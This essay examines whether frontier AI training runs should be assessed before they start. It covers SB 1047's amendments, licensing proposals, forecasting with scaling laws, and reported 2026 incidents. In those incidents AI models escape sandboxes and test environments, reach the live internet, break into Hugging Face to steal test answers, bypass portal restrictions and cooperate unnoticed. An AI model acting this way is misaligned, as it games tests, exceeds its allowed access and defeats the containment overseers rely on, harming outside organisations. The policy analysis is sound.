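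In the text of 16 April, the California Legislature tried to make this clearer by renaming the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and changing "require" to "authorize". A developer could now skip the determination and accept the full set of duties. A later amendment replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability with "provide reasonable assurance" that the model would not have one, and the bill specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The blog post *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* describes the exemption as mostly the old mechanism in clearer words.

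In June the exemption reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which proposed abolishing it in its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The committee found it confusing that developers should assess a model "before it exists", and quoted the Chamber's catch-22 argument in support. It also thought that freeing some models from every later duty on the developer's word contradicted the bill's premise that models above a certain amount of compute are inherently risky.

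The first reason was weak. By June the exemption was optional, so the catch-22 argument fitted the bill even less well than it had in the spring. The second was stronger, especially since an exempted model would have avoided the test at the end of training. But it holds only if exceeding the compute threshold is itself a sign of danger. If the threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, some models above it will be harmless and the law needs an easy way to exempt them.

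Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, made this case in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He thought the exemption had done an excellent job with false positives, because a developer whose model was less capable than others already known to be safe only had to point that out. As the example of the ten training runs shows, most of the burden of a preemptive rule can fall on safe runs, and the exemption would have spared many of them with little effort.

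The Assembly committee noted that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove completely safe, or that testing them might make no sense in five years, when much larger models existed. Its amendments would have let the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold starting in 2027. To be covered, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, a condition that only the legislature could change. Mowshowitz expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below that figure within the year, so the cost condition would have excluded more models from regulation over time. Unlike the exemption, neither the adjustable threshold nor the cost condition could distinguish a weak model from a strong one that had cost the same to train.

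### What the final bill moved, dropped and kept

The same amendments also removed the duty to refrain from starting a run with unreasonable risk, a change that may have mattered more. Instead, the developer had to take "other reasonable measures" to keep its models from posing unreasonable risks. In its commentary, the committee explains the end of the exemption at some length but does not discuss this change. It does object to the word "refrain" in the parallel rule on release, because it feared that a developer might only have to try its best. The committee replaced that rule with a clear prohibition, but it did not do the same for the rule on training, which used the same word.

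The California Legislature passed the final version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) at the end of August. The vote was 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, and the governor vetoed the bill on 29 September, according to Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation. The table compares the bill's text at three stages.

| | March 2024 | June 2024, with the committee's amendments | Final bill, August 2024 |
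|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement before training about what the model could do | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Duty not to start a run with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Security and shutdown capability before training | Yes, unless the developer had cleared the model | Yes | Yes |
| Written protocol before training | Names tests and the results that would count as safe | Names tests and the results that would count as safe | Names a testing procedure |
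| Assessment of the finished model | When training ends, unless the developer had cleared the model | Before use or release | Before release, or before any use beyond training and evaluating the model |
| Outside audit | As appropriate | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release | From 2026, a yearly audit |

The final bill thus no longer required a written judgement of what a planned model might be able to do. A developer could have spent months on a training run without recording whether it expected the model to be dangerous, so if the model later caused harm, nobody could have compared the developer's expectations with the result. The bill also dropped the plain statement that some runs should not start.

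Until August, the bill required the developer's protocol to state before training which test results would be good enough. A developer that sets this pass mark in advance can't quietly lower it after seeing the scores, when it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars and wants to release the model. The final bill required only a procedure for evaluating the risk with reasonable care, so the developer could set the pass mark later.

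The developer still had to do much of the preparation before training. It had to secure the model, be able to shut it down and publish a redacted copy of its protocol, which the Attorney General could see in full on request. A "full shutdown" included stopping training, and the protocol had to describe in detail the conditions that would trigger one. The developer therefore had to think about when it would abandon a run, though it chose the conditions itself.

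Developers also still had to do some forecasting, by implication. Security had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", and a developer can't choose appropriate security for a future model without guessing what the model will be able to do. The protocol also had to set out how the developer would take reasonable care to avoid *producing* a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In a lawsuit, a court could have considered how rigorously the developer had investigated and documented the risks, so a cautious company would probably have written an assessment before training to protect itself. A less cautious one might not have.

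The final bill was stricter about internal use than the early versions. The March version barred unreasonable risk only in "commercial, public, or widespread use", which left it unclear whether a developer could use a dangerous model inside the company. The final bill would have required developers to assess a model before using it for anything other than training or evaluating it, and would have barred those other uses if the model posed an unreasonable risk. This would have applied to a model writing code for its developer or helping to train its successor. Moving the assessment later thus left the training period uncovered but covered much of the period between the end of training and public release.

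By August, the bill also had weaker penalties for violating the duties before training. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists a limit on civil penalties for violations that did no harm. Under the final text, the Attorney General could seek a penalty from a developer over its safety duties only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for a model just over the $100 million threshold. If a developer failed to write a protocol but caused no harm or imminent threat, the state could ask a court to order it to comply but could not fine it. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill's earlier criminal penalty for lying in a required statement had also been removed. The bill had become partly reactive, because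 the duties applied before training but most fines required harm or an imminent threat.

### Salvador's training authorization

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposed a full approval rule for the United States, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need the consent of a new agency, the Federal AI Administration, to pass each of a series of gates. The proposal shows in more detail than SB 1047 how a regulator might use a forecast.

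The developer first discusses the design informally with the agency, while still choosing it. The developer then reports how much compute it intends to use. The assessment normally ends here for training runs below 10^26 operations, but the agency can continue it for a smaller run if the design is unusual enough to make compute a poor guide to risk.

For most larger runs, the agency appoints a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior inspectors. The developer sends the board an application with five parts:

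- **Model details:** the design, the training data and how the developer plans to make the model available.
- **Timeline:** the exact amount of compute and the order of the training stages.
- **Capability estimates:** predicted test scores for copies of the model saved at various points in training, called checkpoints, with a range of tolerance around each prediction.
- **Safety measures:** the tests and protections for the training period, strong enough to handle abilities somewhat beyond those predicted.
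- **Security:** proof that the data centres can resist the kinds of attackers that a model with the predicted abilities would attract.

The board can inspect the developer's sites and demand information. It checks whether the security and safety measures are in place and whether the arguments behind the predictions are reasonable. If the board is satisfied, the agency issues a Training Authorization and the developer can start training.

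During training, the developer tests the model at each checkpoint and compares the scores with its predictions. Suppose it predicted that a third of the way through training, the model would solve 20 to 35% of the problems on a hacking test. A score of 30% would change nothing. If the model solved 50%, the developer would have to revise its later predictions, and it might need stronger security if the new predictions were much higher. In extreme cases, the board could stop the run. Salvador gives the example of a model that already matches the best in the world after a third of its training and is still expected to improve a great deal. The board could also order a pause if it would not have authorised the run based on the revised forecast.

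A developer would have reasons to predict a model's abilities accurately. If it predicted too much ability, it would pay for security it didn't need, and if it predicted too little, it would risk a pause in the middle of an expensive run. This is better than a rule that only requires developers to submit a forecast. An early forecast can be useful even if it is wrong about the finished model, because the first few checkpoints can reveal the error while there is still time to act.

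The tolerance range is the weak point. A developer that wants to avoid pauses has a reason to ask for a wide one, and the board will find it hard to refuse if the design is new. Salvador accepts that particularly novel models may need large ranges and suggests narrowing them as training goes on. But these are also the models in which a regulator most wants to catch surprises. Salvador also notes that methods based on scaling laws will not necessarily detect abilities that appear suddenly.

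The scheme also needs some updating because post-training matters more now than in 2024, when Salvador could assume that pre-training used the vast majority of the compute and that fine-tuning mostly gave the model a narrower purpose. The application already has to list the post-training stages in its timeline, but a regulator today would probably want separate predictions and more frequent checkpoints for those stages.

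During training, the agency writes the Certification Basis, a list of requirements that the finished model must meet, and the developer plans an experiment for each requirement to show that the model meets it. Doing this work during the months of training should reduce delay afterwards. It also fixes most of the standards before the final results arrive, a step that the last version of SB 1047 no longer required. The agency can still add conditions if a checkpoint reveals something new. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the agency decides whether the developer may deploy the model, and on what terms.

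Salvador lists five major obstacles to the scheme, which gives a regulator the power to stop a training run. Developers might use models without permission, for instance inside the company. Nobody yet has a complete list of what makes a model ready for release, or reliable experiments to test each item. A compute threshold may be a poor filter for safe models, and the process could slow American innovation. Salvador suggests that a first version might require approval only before release, then add approval before training when models become more attractive to thieves.

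### Belfield's path from notice to approval

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes reaching much the same point gradually. It starts from four duties that governments had already begun to impose or discuss, and describes how each could become stricter as models become more capable.

The most important duty here begins as a requirement to give notice of a large training run. Later, regulators could require a risk assessment before the run, in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants have to provide one. For a training run, it would include evidence about the model's expected abilities and risks, details of the security measures and plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on the safety case, or licensed auditors could carry out the assessment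 themselves.

A safety case has to connect the evidence to a conclusion, unlike a form with boxes to fill in. A developer might argue that its model will probably be unable to help design a pathogen, and that even if this forecast is wrong, only a few vetted employees will have access during training and frequent tests will reveal the ability before anyone else discovers it. A reviewer can then challenge each step. If the first claim looks doubtful, the reviewer knows to examine the access controls and the tests, because the case then depends on them.

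In the last stage, the developer could not start the training run until it had convinced the regulator that the risks were low enough. Rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments also need a regulator's approval in advance.

Forecast quality matters much more at this stage than in earlier ones. A vague forecast makes a safety case less useful, but under an approval rule it could block a harmless run.

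Belfield argues that the burden would be small. Only a handful of companies do frontier training runs, each once or twice a year, and they already assess risks when planning them, so sharing an assessment with the government would add little work. This is persuasive for a required assessment, but much less so for required approval, where the main cost may be chips sitting idle while a regulator decides. Belfield doesn't quantify that wait.

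The other three duties would support the first. Developers would have to meet fixed security standards rather than just describe their security. Belfield uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND and reports that in 2024 no company had reached level three, which would likely stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Data centres would have to accept audits rather than just report their size, so that a developer couldn't hide a run. One proposed method sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, without showing the auditor what they are working on. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Finally, developers that now share their own test results would need a regulator's permission, based on independent tests, to release the riskiest models.

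Governments could enforce these requirements by allowing only companies that comply to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. The plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge concentrations of these chips. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed that need.

### What an assessment would contain

SB 1047, Salvador and Belfield call for overlapping information, and together they suggest six items for an assessment before training. Some are facts, some are forecasts, and some are promises about what the developer will do later, so they differ in how far anyone can check them before the run starts. The sample entries are invented.

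| Item | Sample entry | Type | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned compute and data | 3 × 10^27 operations at two named data centres; no data on dangerous viruses | Fact about the plan | Chip and cloud records, inspection of the data |
| Predicted abilities | Will solve 50 to 70% of the problems on a hacking test by the end of training | Forecast | Review the reasoning now, compare with checkpoints later |
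| Results from smaller models | A model trained with a hundredth of the compute solved 12% | Fact | Repeat the test |
| Security | Only 40 employees can reach the weights | Fact today, promise for the rest of the run | Inspection before and during training |
| Stopping conditions | Pause if any checkpoint solves more than 75% | Promise | Compare the checkpoint results with what the developer did |
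| Test plan | Outside experts will test for help with biological weapons at every fourth checkpoint | Promise | Records of the tests |

An assessment before training uses measurements of smaller models to make predictions about the planned model. It should present the measurements separately from the predictions, because a long list of accurate measurements can make the predictions look more certain than they are.

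The law should also treat the three types differently. A developer that misstates a fact has either lied or been careless, so a penalty makes sense. A forecast can be wrong even if the developer was honest and competent, so the fair test is whether it used the evidence available at the time. Early versions of SB 1047 required a forecast under penalty of perjury and then needed the good-faith rule to soften the effect.

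Stopping conditions constrain a developer less if it can easily change them. Early versions of SB 1047 let a developer rewrite its protocol and gave it ten business days to send the new copy to the state. The final bill allowed 30 days after a material change. It still required reasonable care throughout, but because training runs last two to six months, a developer could have relaxed a stopping condition, trained past the old limit for several weeks, and only then told the Attorney General. An assessment that relies on stopping conditions should require the developer to report any change before acting on it.

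## The argument that checking before training differs from checking before release

After training, a developer can measure most of what an assessment before training has to predict. Anyone who wants the law to require the earlier assessment therefore has to show what would go wrong if the developer waited. The usual argument has four premises.

1. A model can do harm before its release, while the developer is training it, testing it or using it internally.
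2. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as the weights exist.
3. A finished model is harder to refuse than a planned one.
4. A developer has to settle some things before training starts, including the data, the scale and the security of the run.

If these premises are true, a check just before release comes too late for some dangers, but the check doesn't necessarily have to come before training. The developer could test the model partway through training, or just before its own staff start using it, and would then be examining a real model instead of a forecast. A premise therefore justifies an assessment before training only if it describes a problem that these intermediate checks can't solve.

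### Harm before release in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its models, some of them unreleased, exceeded the limits it had set. One clearly happened during training. On 20 September a research model working on a search task was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it reached the live internet and contacted a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run ended only when someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. TechSpot mentions no damage to anyone outside OpenAI.

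OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

The most serious incident happened during testing. In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database and had used four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that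 nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion and work out what had happened. Experts estimated that the computation OpenAI used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

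One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A law that required checks only before release would not have applied to it.

Internal use has so far caused milder problems. In July, OpenAI withdrew a model from its staff after they found failures its tests had missed. The model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. OpenAI explained that each step a model takes can look acceptable while the whole sequence has a result nobody would have approved. A short test may not reveal that kind of failure, which is one reason internal use can be risky even after a model has passed its tests.

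Some other incidents are harder to assign to a stage. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and reposted it elsewhere. No nonpublic information seems to have leaked. In June another agent got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and according to TechSpot the Australian authorities learned of it only in September.

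The first premise is therefore true. The evidence is good for testing, where outsiders suffered harm, but much weaker for training itself. None of the reported harm comes close to the $500 million of damage specified in early versions of SB 1047, but the incidents show that a model can reach outsiders before anyone decides to release it.

It is much less clear that an assessment before training would have prevented them. In its safety case for the September run, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, so writing the safety case in advance did not stop the incident, although it did show which part of the argument had failed.

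The September run must also have started from a model that could already carry out search tasks, so OpenAI could have tested that model before the run began. The safety documentation that OpenAI called for later that month would be a check at roughly this point. Similarly, once OpenAI had the models that attacked Hugging Face, it could have examined them to check whether its test environment was strong enough to contain them. Both incidents are good evidence for checking before release, but they don't show that the check had to come before the model existed.

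### Stolen weights

A thief can steal a copy of a model saved halfway through training, and a ban on releasing the model would not stop the thief from using it. None of the incidents above was a theft of weights, so this premise depends more on reasoning and knowledge of security than on past cases. Belfield reported that in 2024 no developer had security that would reliably keep out criminal gangs.

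CFG adds that developers may create dangerous models that they have no plans to release. They might do so deliberately, to study safety methods, or accidentally, discovering the danger only in internal tests. OpenAI's prototype shows that companies keep strong models of this kind. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, which suggests the company saw some danger in merely having it.

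A hypothetical example illustrates when the risk of theft is a reason for better security and when it is a reason not to train. Suppose a model would be worth $3 billion and cost $2 billion to train, for a net gain of $1 billion. There is a 2% chance that thieves will steal the weights before release and cause $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, which cancels the gain. Better security would cost $0.2 billion and cut the chance of theft to 0.5%, reducing the expected harm to $0.25 billion. With that security, the training run is worth $0.55 billion and should go ahead.

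If the thieves would instead cause $500 billion of harm, the expected harm is $2.5 billion even with the better security, and the run should not start. Someone has to decide not to create the model whenever the thieves would cause more than $160 billion of harm. For smaller harms, a law requiring every large run to have good security would be enough, and nobody would have to predict what a particular model could do.

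As an intermediate option, the developer could start training, test the saved copies as it goes, and delete them all at the first sign of a dangerous ability. This gives thieves less time and works well if the ability appears gradually, but not if one copy is harmless and the next is already worth stealing.

So theft is a reason to assess a run in advance only when the model might be too dangerous to train even with the best security available. *Certified Safe* is right that regulation should begin early in development to protect against theft, but for most models a security requirement would be early enough.

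### Whether a finished model is harder to refuse

By the time a model is finished, the developer has spent the money, customers may be waiting, competitors may be about to release something similar, and the benefits are easy to demonstrate. Saying no seems clearly easier a year earlier, when the model is only a plan.

OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model fits this. In early August the company said it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra and slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also said it would eventually release the model. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and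 work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "Critical" category for hacking, and the company responded by preparing stronger safeguards for release.

The company was stricter with two models that were not products. It deactivated the prototype from the Hugging Face incident, and it abandoned the model that reached the internet in September, planning to replace it with one from a fresh training run. But these are only three models from one company, and Astra may have been the only one of the three that safeguards could make acceptable.

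There is also good reason to think that a finished model can be easier to refuse than one that hasn't been trained, because a regulator can point to what it did in a test. OpenAI slowed Astra because of evaluations of a model it had already built, and sceptics inside the company could have dismissed a forecast of the same ability much more easily.

Checking earlier also doesn't help if the regulator doesn't want to refuse anything. According to Condon, President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A government with that attitude would probably approve a planned training run as readily as a finished model. Within companies, the same people may decide at both stages. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that defines the Critical category, an internal group advises on safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice.

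### How a release rule can work backwards

The strongest objection to the argument is that developers plan ahead. A rule that applies only at release can still prevent a dangerous training run, because a developer that expects to fail the release check has no reason to pay for the run.

Suppose a model will be worth $3 billion, costs $2 billion to train, and will need $1.5 billion of safeguards before the regulator allows its release. The developer can expect to lose $0.5 billion (3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5), so it doesn't train the model. It has in effect assessed the model before training, with its own money at stake, without a law requiring it to.

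The developer may be unsure whether it will have to pay for the safeguards. If *p* is the chance that it can release the model without them, its expected profit in billions is

−0.5 + 1.5*p*,

and it will train if *p* is more than one third. There are two quite different reasons why *p* might be that high. The developer may honestly not know whether the model will be dangerous, in which case training it is a reasonable way to find out, and the release check will deal with the bad outcomes. Or the developer may expect the regulator to give in, in which case the rule no longer deters it.

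A regulator might give in even if it is honest and nobody lobbies it. Once the model exists, the $2 billion has already been spent, and blocking release won't recover it. A regulator that considers only future costs and benefits will therefore approve some models that nobody should have trained. In the table below, the regulator makes the best decision for society at the time, the safeguards cost $1.5 billion and remove all the harm where they exist, and the developer pays for none of the harm.

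| Expected harm without safeguards | Do safeguards exist? | Best decision before training | Best decision once the model exists | Does the developer train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | Yes | Don't train | Release without safeguards | Yes |
| $2 billion | No | Don't train | Release | Yes |
| $5 billion | Yes | Don't train | Release with safeguards | No |
| $5 billion | No | Don't train | Refuse | No |

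Training and releasing the model with $2 billion of expected harm would bring $3 billion in benefits, but it would also require $2 billion in training costs. Society would lose $1 billion overall, so the run should not happen. After training, those costs are already spent, and releasing the model would bring $3 billion in benefits and $2 billion in harm, so the regulator should allow it. The developer can predict this, so it trains the model, makes $1 billion, and leaves society as a whole $1 billion worse off.

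The release rule works better when the expected harm is $5 billion, because the regulator then has good reason to be firm even if it ignores what the training cost. This is somewhat surprising, since people usually worry about weak regulators when the risk is a catastrophe. But the rule depends on the regulator getting the odds right. If the regulator sees a 1% chance of $500 billion of harm, the expected harm is $5 billion and it refuses. If the developer persuades it that the chance is only 0.4%, the expected harm falls to $2 billion and it approves. Disputes about such small probabilities are hard to settle, and the developer will have billions of dollars at stake.

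The law could fix the pass mark before training and make it difficult to change, as the early versions of SB 1047 did in part. The regulator would then have to refuse a model that failed, even if approving it looked better at the time. This would take less work than assessing every run in advance, because nobody would have to forecast whether the model would pass. The difficulty of refusing a finished model is therefore a stronger reason to set the standard before training than to judge the model before training.

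The release rule also fails to deter a developer that can profit from the model without releasing it. If internal use would add $0.6 billion to the $3 billion from release, the developer now expects to make $0.1 billion (3 + 0.6 − 2 − 1.5), so it trains the model. It doesn't have to pay for the safeguards until release, and staff may use the model for months without them. If internal use were worth more than $2 billion, the developer would train the model even if it knew it could never release it.

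Requiring the safeguards before internal use, rather than before release, would solve much of this. The developer would still find the training run worth doing, but the model would have its safeguards when staff began to use it. A firm rule on internal use would also influence the developer's earlier decisions, as a firm release rule does. Neither rule makes the developer take account of theft, or of harm to outsiders during training, unless it expects to pay for them in some other way.

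### Choices that a developer makes before the run

A later check could reveal a bad choice of data, scale or security, but by then it may be expensive or impossible to fix. This premise is stronger for some choices than for others.

Training data is the clearest example of why checking before training differs from checking before release. If a developer trains a model on detailed material about dangerous viruses, it can later train the model not to share that information. But someone who stole the model could cheaply undo this safety training, and would have good reason to. To be more confident that the information is gone, the developer would have to remove the material from the data and pay to train the model again from the start. This applies mainly to pre-training, because in reinforcement learning the developer can change the tasks during training.

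A law could ban certain data from all large training runs. That would be easy to check and would need no forecast, but it would also affect developers that wanted the data for medical research and had the security to handle it. If each run were assessed instead, the rule could vary from run to run.

Scale is easier to correct, because a developer can stop a huge run halfway, losing part of its money but perhaps avoiding the danger. Even so, a developer can also make decisions about scale before a run, as OpenAI did in August. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This was very close to the "responsible training" that Shevlane and colleagues had proposed three years earlier. The pause was voluntary and followed an attack on another company and worrying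 results from Astra, so OpenAI's reasons for caution about a run that had not begun came from models that already existed.

A developer can tighten security during a run, though OpenAI's experience suggests that this is disruptive. After the Hugging Face incident, the company reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. In August, many of the jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. A developer that knows this before training can book enough chips, while one that finds out halfway through has to slow down or cut back on monitoring.

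By October OpenAI had decided to build one of these protections into every frontier run. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company's models would no longer have internet access during training. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news article, adds that research jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds, whereas the September run had gone on for hours.

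Security has to be in place when a training run starts, because improving it midway does nothing about a copy that someone has already stolen. But a law could require the same strict security for every run above a compute threshold, without anyone having to predict anything about the individual model. An assessment is useful here if the strictest security is too expensive to require of everyone, or if even that may not be enough.

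### A check before internal use instead

These points suggest an alternative to assessment before training. The law could require strong security from the first day of a large training run, tests at intervals during the run, and a full assessment before the developer's staff start using the model, while still requiring a check before release. All of these requirements except security would rely on testing a model that already exists.

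Developers have already taken up parts of this approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), the company also introduced a compulsory alignment test for Astra, to check that the model behaves as intended before wider internal use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for any model in the Critical category, whether or not the company plans to release it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists tests during training and commitments to halt development among the contents of such policies. A California bill introduced in December 2026 would legally require assessment before internal use and let the state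 suspend training, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

The rival approach would have covered most of what went wrong in 2026. It would have applied to the prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it would have required a check before staff used the model that posted to GitHub. It would also avoid the worst problem with assessment before training, that a developer has to describe a model that does not exist yet.

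However, someone has to run the model to test it, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. OpenAI checked Astra's alignment before "broader" internal deployment, which implies that some people were already using it. The developer therefore has to decide how strong the test environment should be before it knows what the model can do. It can reduce the guesswork by testing in small steps, starting with the weakest copies and the tightest restrictions. It would still have to forecast, but only how each copy will differ from the last.

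Checks during training also depend on working controls and on people noticing what is going on. In September, the shutdown failed even though the alert worked. Before the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini, OpenAI's agents had been cooperating for months, apparently without the company knowing. A law that relied on these checks would need to make developers test their shutdown systems before a run.

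The pressure to continue also grows during a training run. A developer that has spent $1 billion of a planned $2 billion will compare the remaining $1 billion with the value of the finished model, so stopping then is harder than never starting, though easier than withholding the finished model. OpenAI has stopped training twice, and Condon reports that it expects to have to stop again. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying some models and releasing others to selected partners first, and that "neither is stopping". OpenAI's pauses were easier to accept because the company and its investors could expect training to resume.

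The rival approach therefore deals with nearly all the harm from testing and internal use, and with much of the harm from training and theft. The first premise is true, but it mostly supports earlier testing. The risk of theft is a reason for security from the first day, and the difficulty of refusing a finished model is a reason for a pass mark that the developer can't change. The fourth premise is the main reason to treat assessment before training as distinct, because only a decision made beforehand can keep dangerous material out of the pre-training data, or match the security to the particular run before there is anything to steal.

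Because a model can be stolen or do harm during training, checking before training matters in one more case, which is rarer and more important. If a model might be so dangerous that no available security could contain it, the only adequate safeguard is not to train it, which no later check can ensure. A mistaken forecast would also do the most damage in this case, since the developer might give up a harmless and valuable model or train one it could not control.

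## Whether a model's dangers can be foreseen before it is trained

A developer that decides not to train a model because it might be dangerous is relying on a forecast. Developers already make forecasts before large training runs, mainly to avoid wasting money, and they can predict quite accurately how good a planned model will be at predicting text. Predicting whether the model will be able to break into a bank's network is much harder, and forecasts of that kind have a mixed record.

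### From small training runs to a forecast

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its average error is the "loss". Some companies report perplexity instead, which is the same measure on a different scale. A scaling law gives the loss as a function of compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

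L(C) = c / C^γ + h

Here C is the number of operations in the training run, and h is the loss that would remain no matter how large the run was. The developer trains several small models, finds the values of c, γ and h that best match their losses, and then puts the planned run's compute into the formula.

A developer can't tell much from a predicted loss about whether a model could help with a cyberattack, so it also has to predict the model's scores on particular tests. To do this, it fits a second curve relating the small models' losses to their scores. The curve is often S-shaped because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%.

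| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Problems solved on a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.4 | 2% |
| 10^22 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 10^24 | 1.8 | 20% |
| 10^26 (forecast) | 1.7 | 27% |

In the first three rows, the gap between the loss and 1.6 halves each time compute grows a hundredfold (γ is about 0.15), so the forecast loss for the large run is 1.7. Each fall of 0.1 in the loss multiplies the odds of solving a problem by 1.5, which gives a forecast score of about 27%.

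A modest error in the loss forecast has little effect on the predicted score. If the loss came out at 1.74, the predicted score would drop only to 24%. An error in the second curve would be more serious. Suppose most of the problems need several skills at once, and the model picks up the last of those skills somewhere between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. The real score might then be 70%, and the developer could not have foreseen this from the first three rows.

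OpenAI made predictable scaling a large part of its GPT-4 project, which it described in 2023. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) quotes the company as reporting "very predictable behavior across multiple scales" and arguing that having a sense of a model's abilities before training it can improve decisions about safety. GPT-4 was developed when pre-training used nearly all of the compute, so its abilities were easier to forecast than those of later models.

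Loss is still predictable. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). But small changes in loss can hide enormous changes in ability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, and that its models began resolving open mathematical problems around that point. Someone could have predicted that loss years earlier without knowing that models would gain this ability.

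### How often predicted scores come true

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for where predictability is lost. They took five families of openly available models and twelve multiple-choice tests, and measured how closely each model's result on each question followed its training compute. They began with the probability a model assigned to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. On the science test they used as their main illustration, this probability closely followed compute for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the other listed answers, as a multiple-choice test does, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

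Performance on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers as well as to the correct one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 30%, but raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 5% to 35%. It now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at producing the correct answer. A forecaster therefore has to predict how both probabilities will change. This explains only part of the difficulty of predicting dangerous abilities, since tasks such as breaking into a computer aren't multiple-choice questions.

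*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Small differences in method, such as the number of answer choices, also mattered. Of ten tasks that two research groups had both used, three showed different trends in the two sets of results.

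The 39% figure slightly understates how many tasks are predictable, because a task counted only if it closely fitted a simple curve. One task seemed to have no trend in one group's results because the models were too similar, but a trend appeared across the other group's wider range of models. A frontier developer can also train more and larger test models than academics can.

But sudden jumps matter most for safety, and extra test models don't help if all of them score close to zero. For example, *Certified Safe* notes that no model trained before 2020 did much better than guessing on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. By 2024 the best models scored about 90%.

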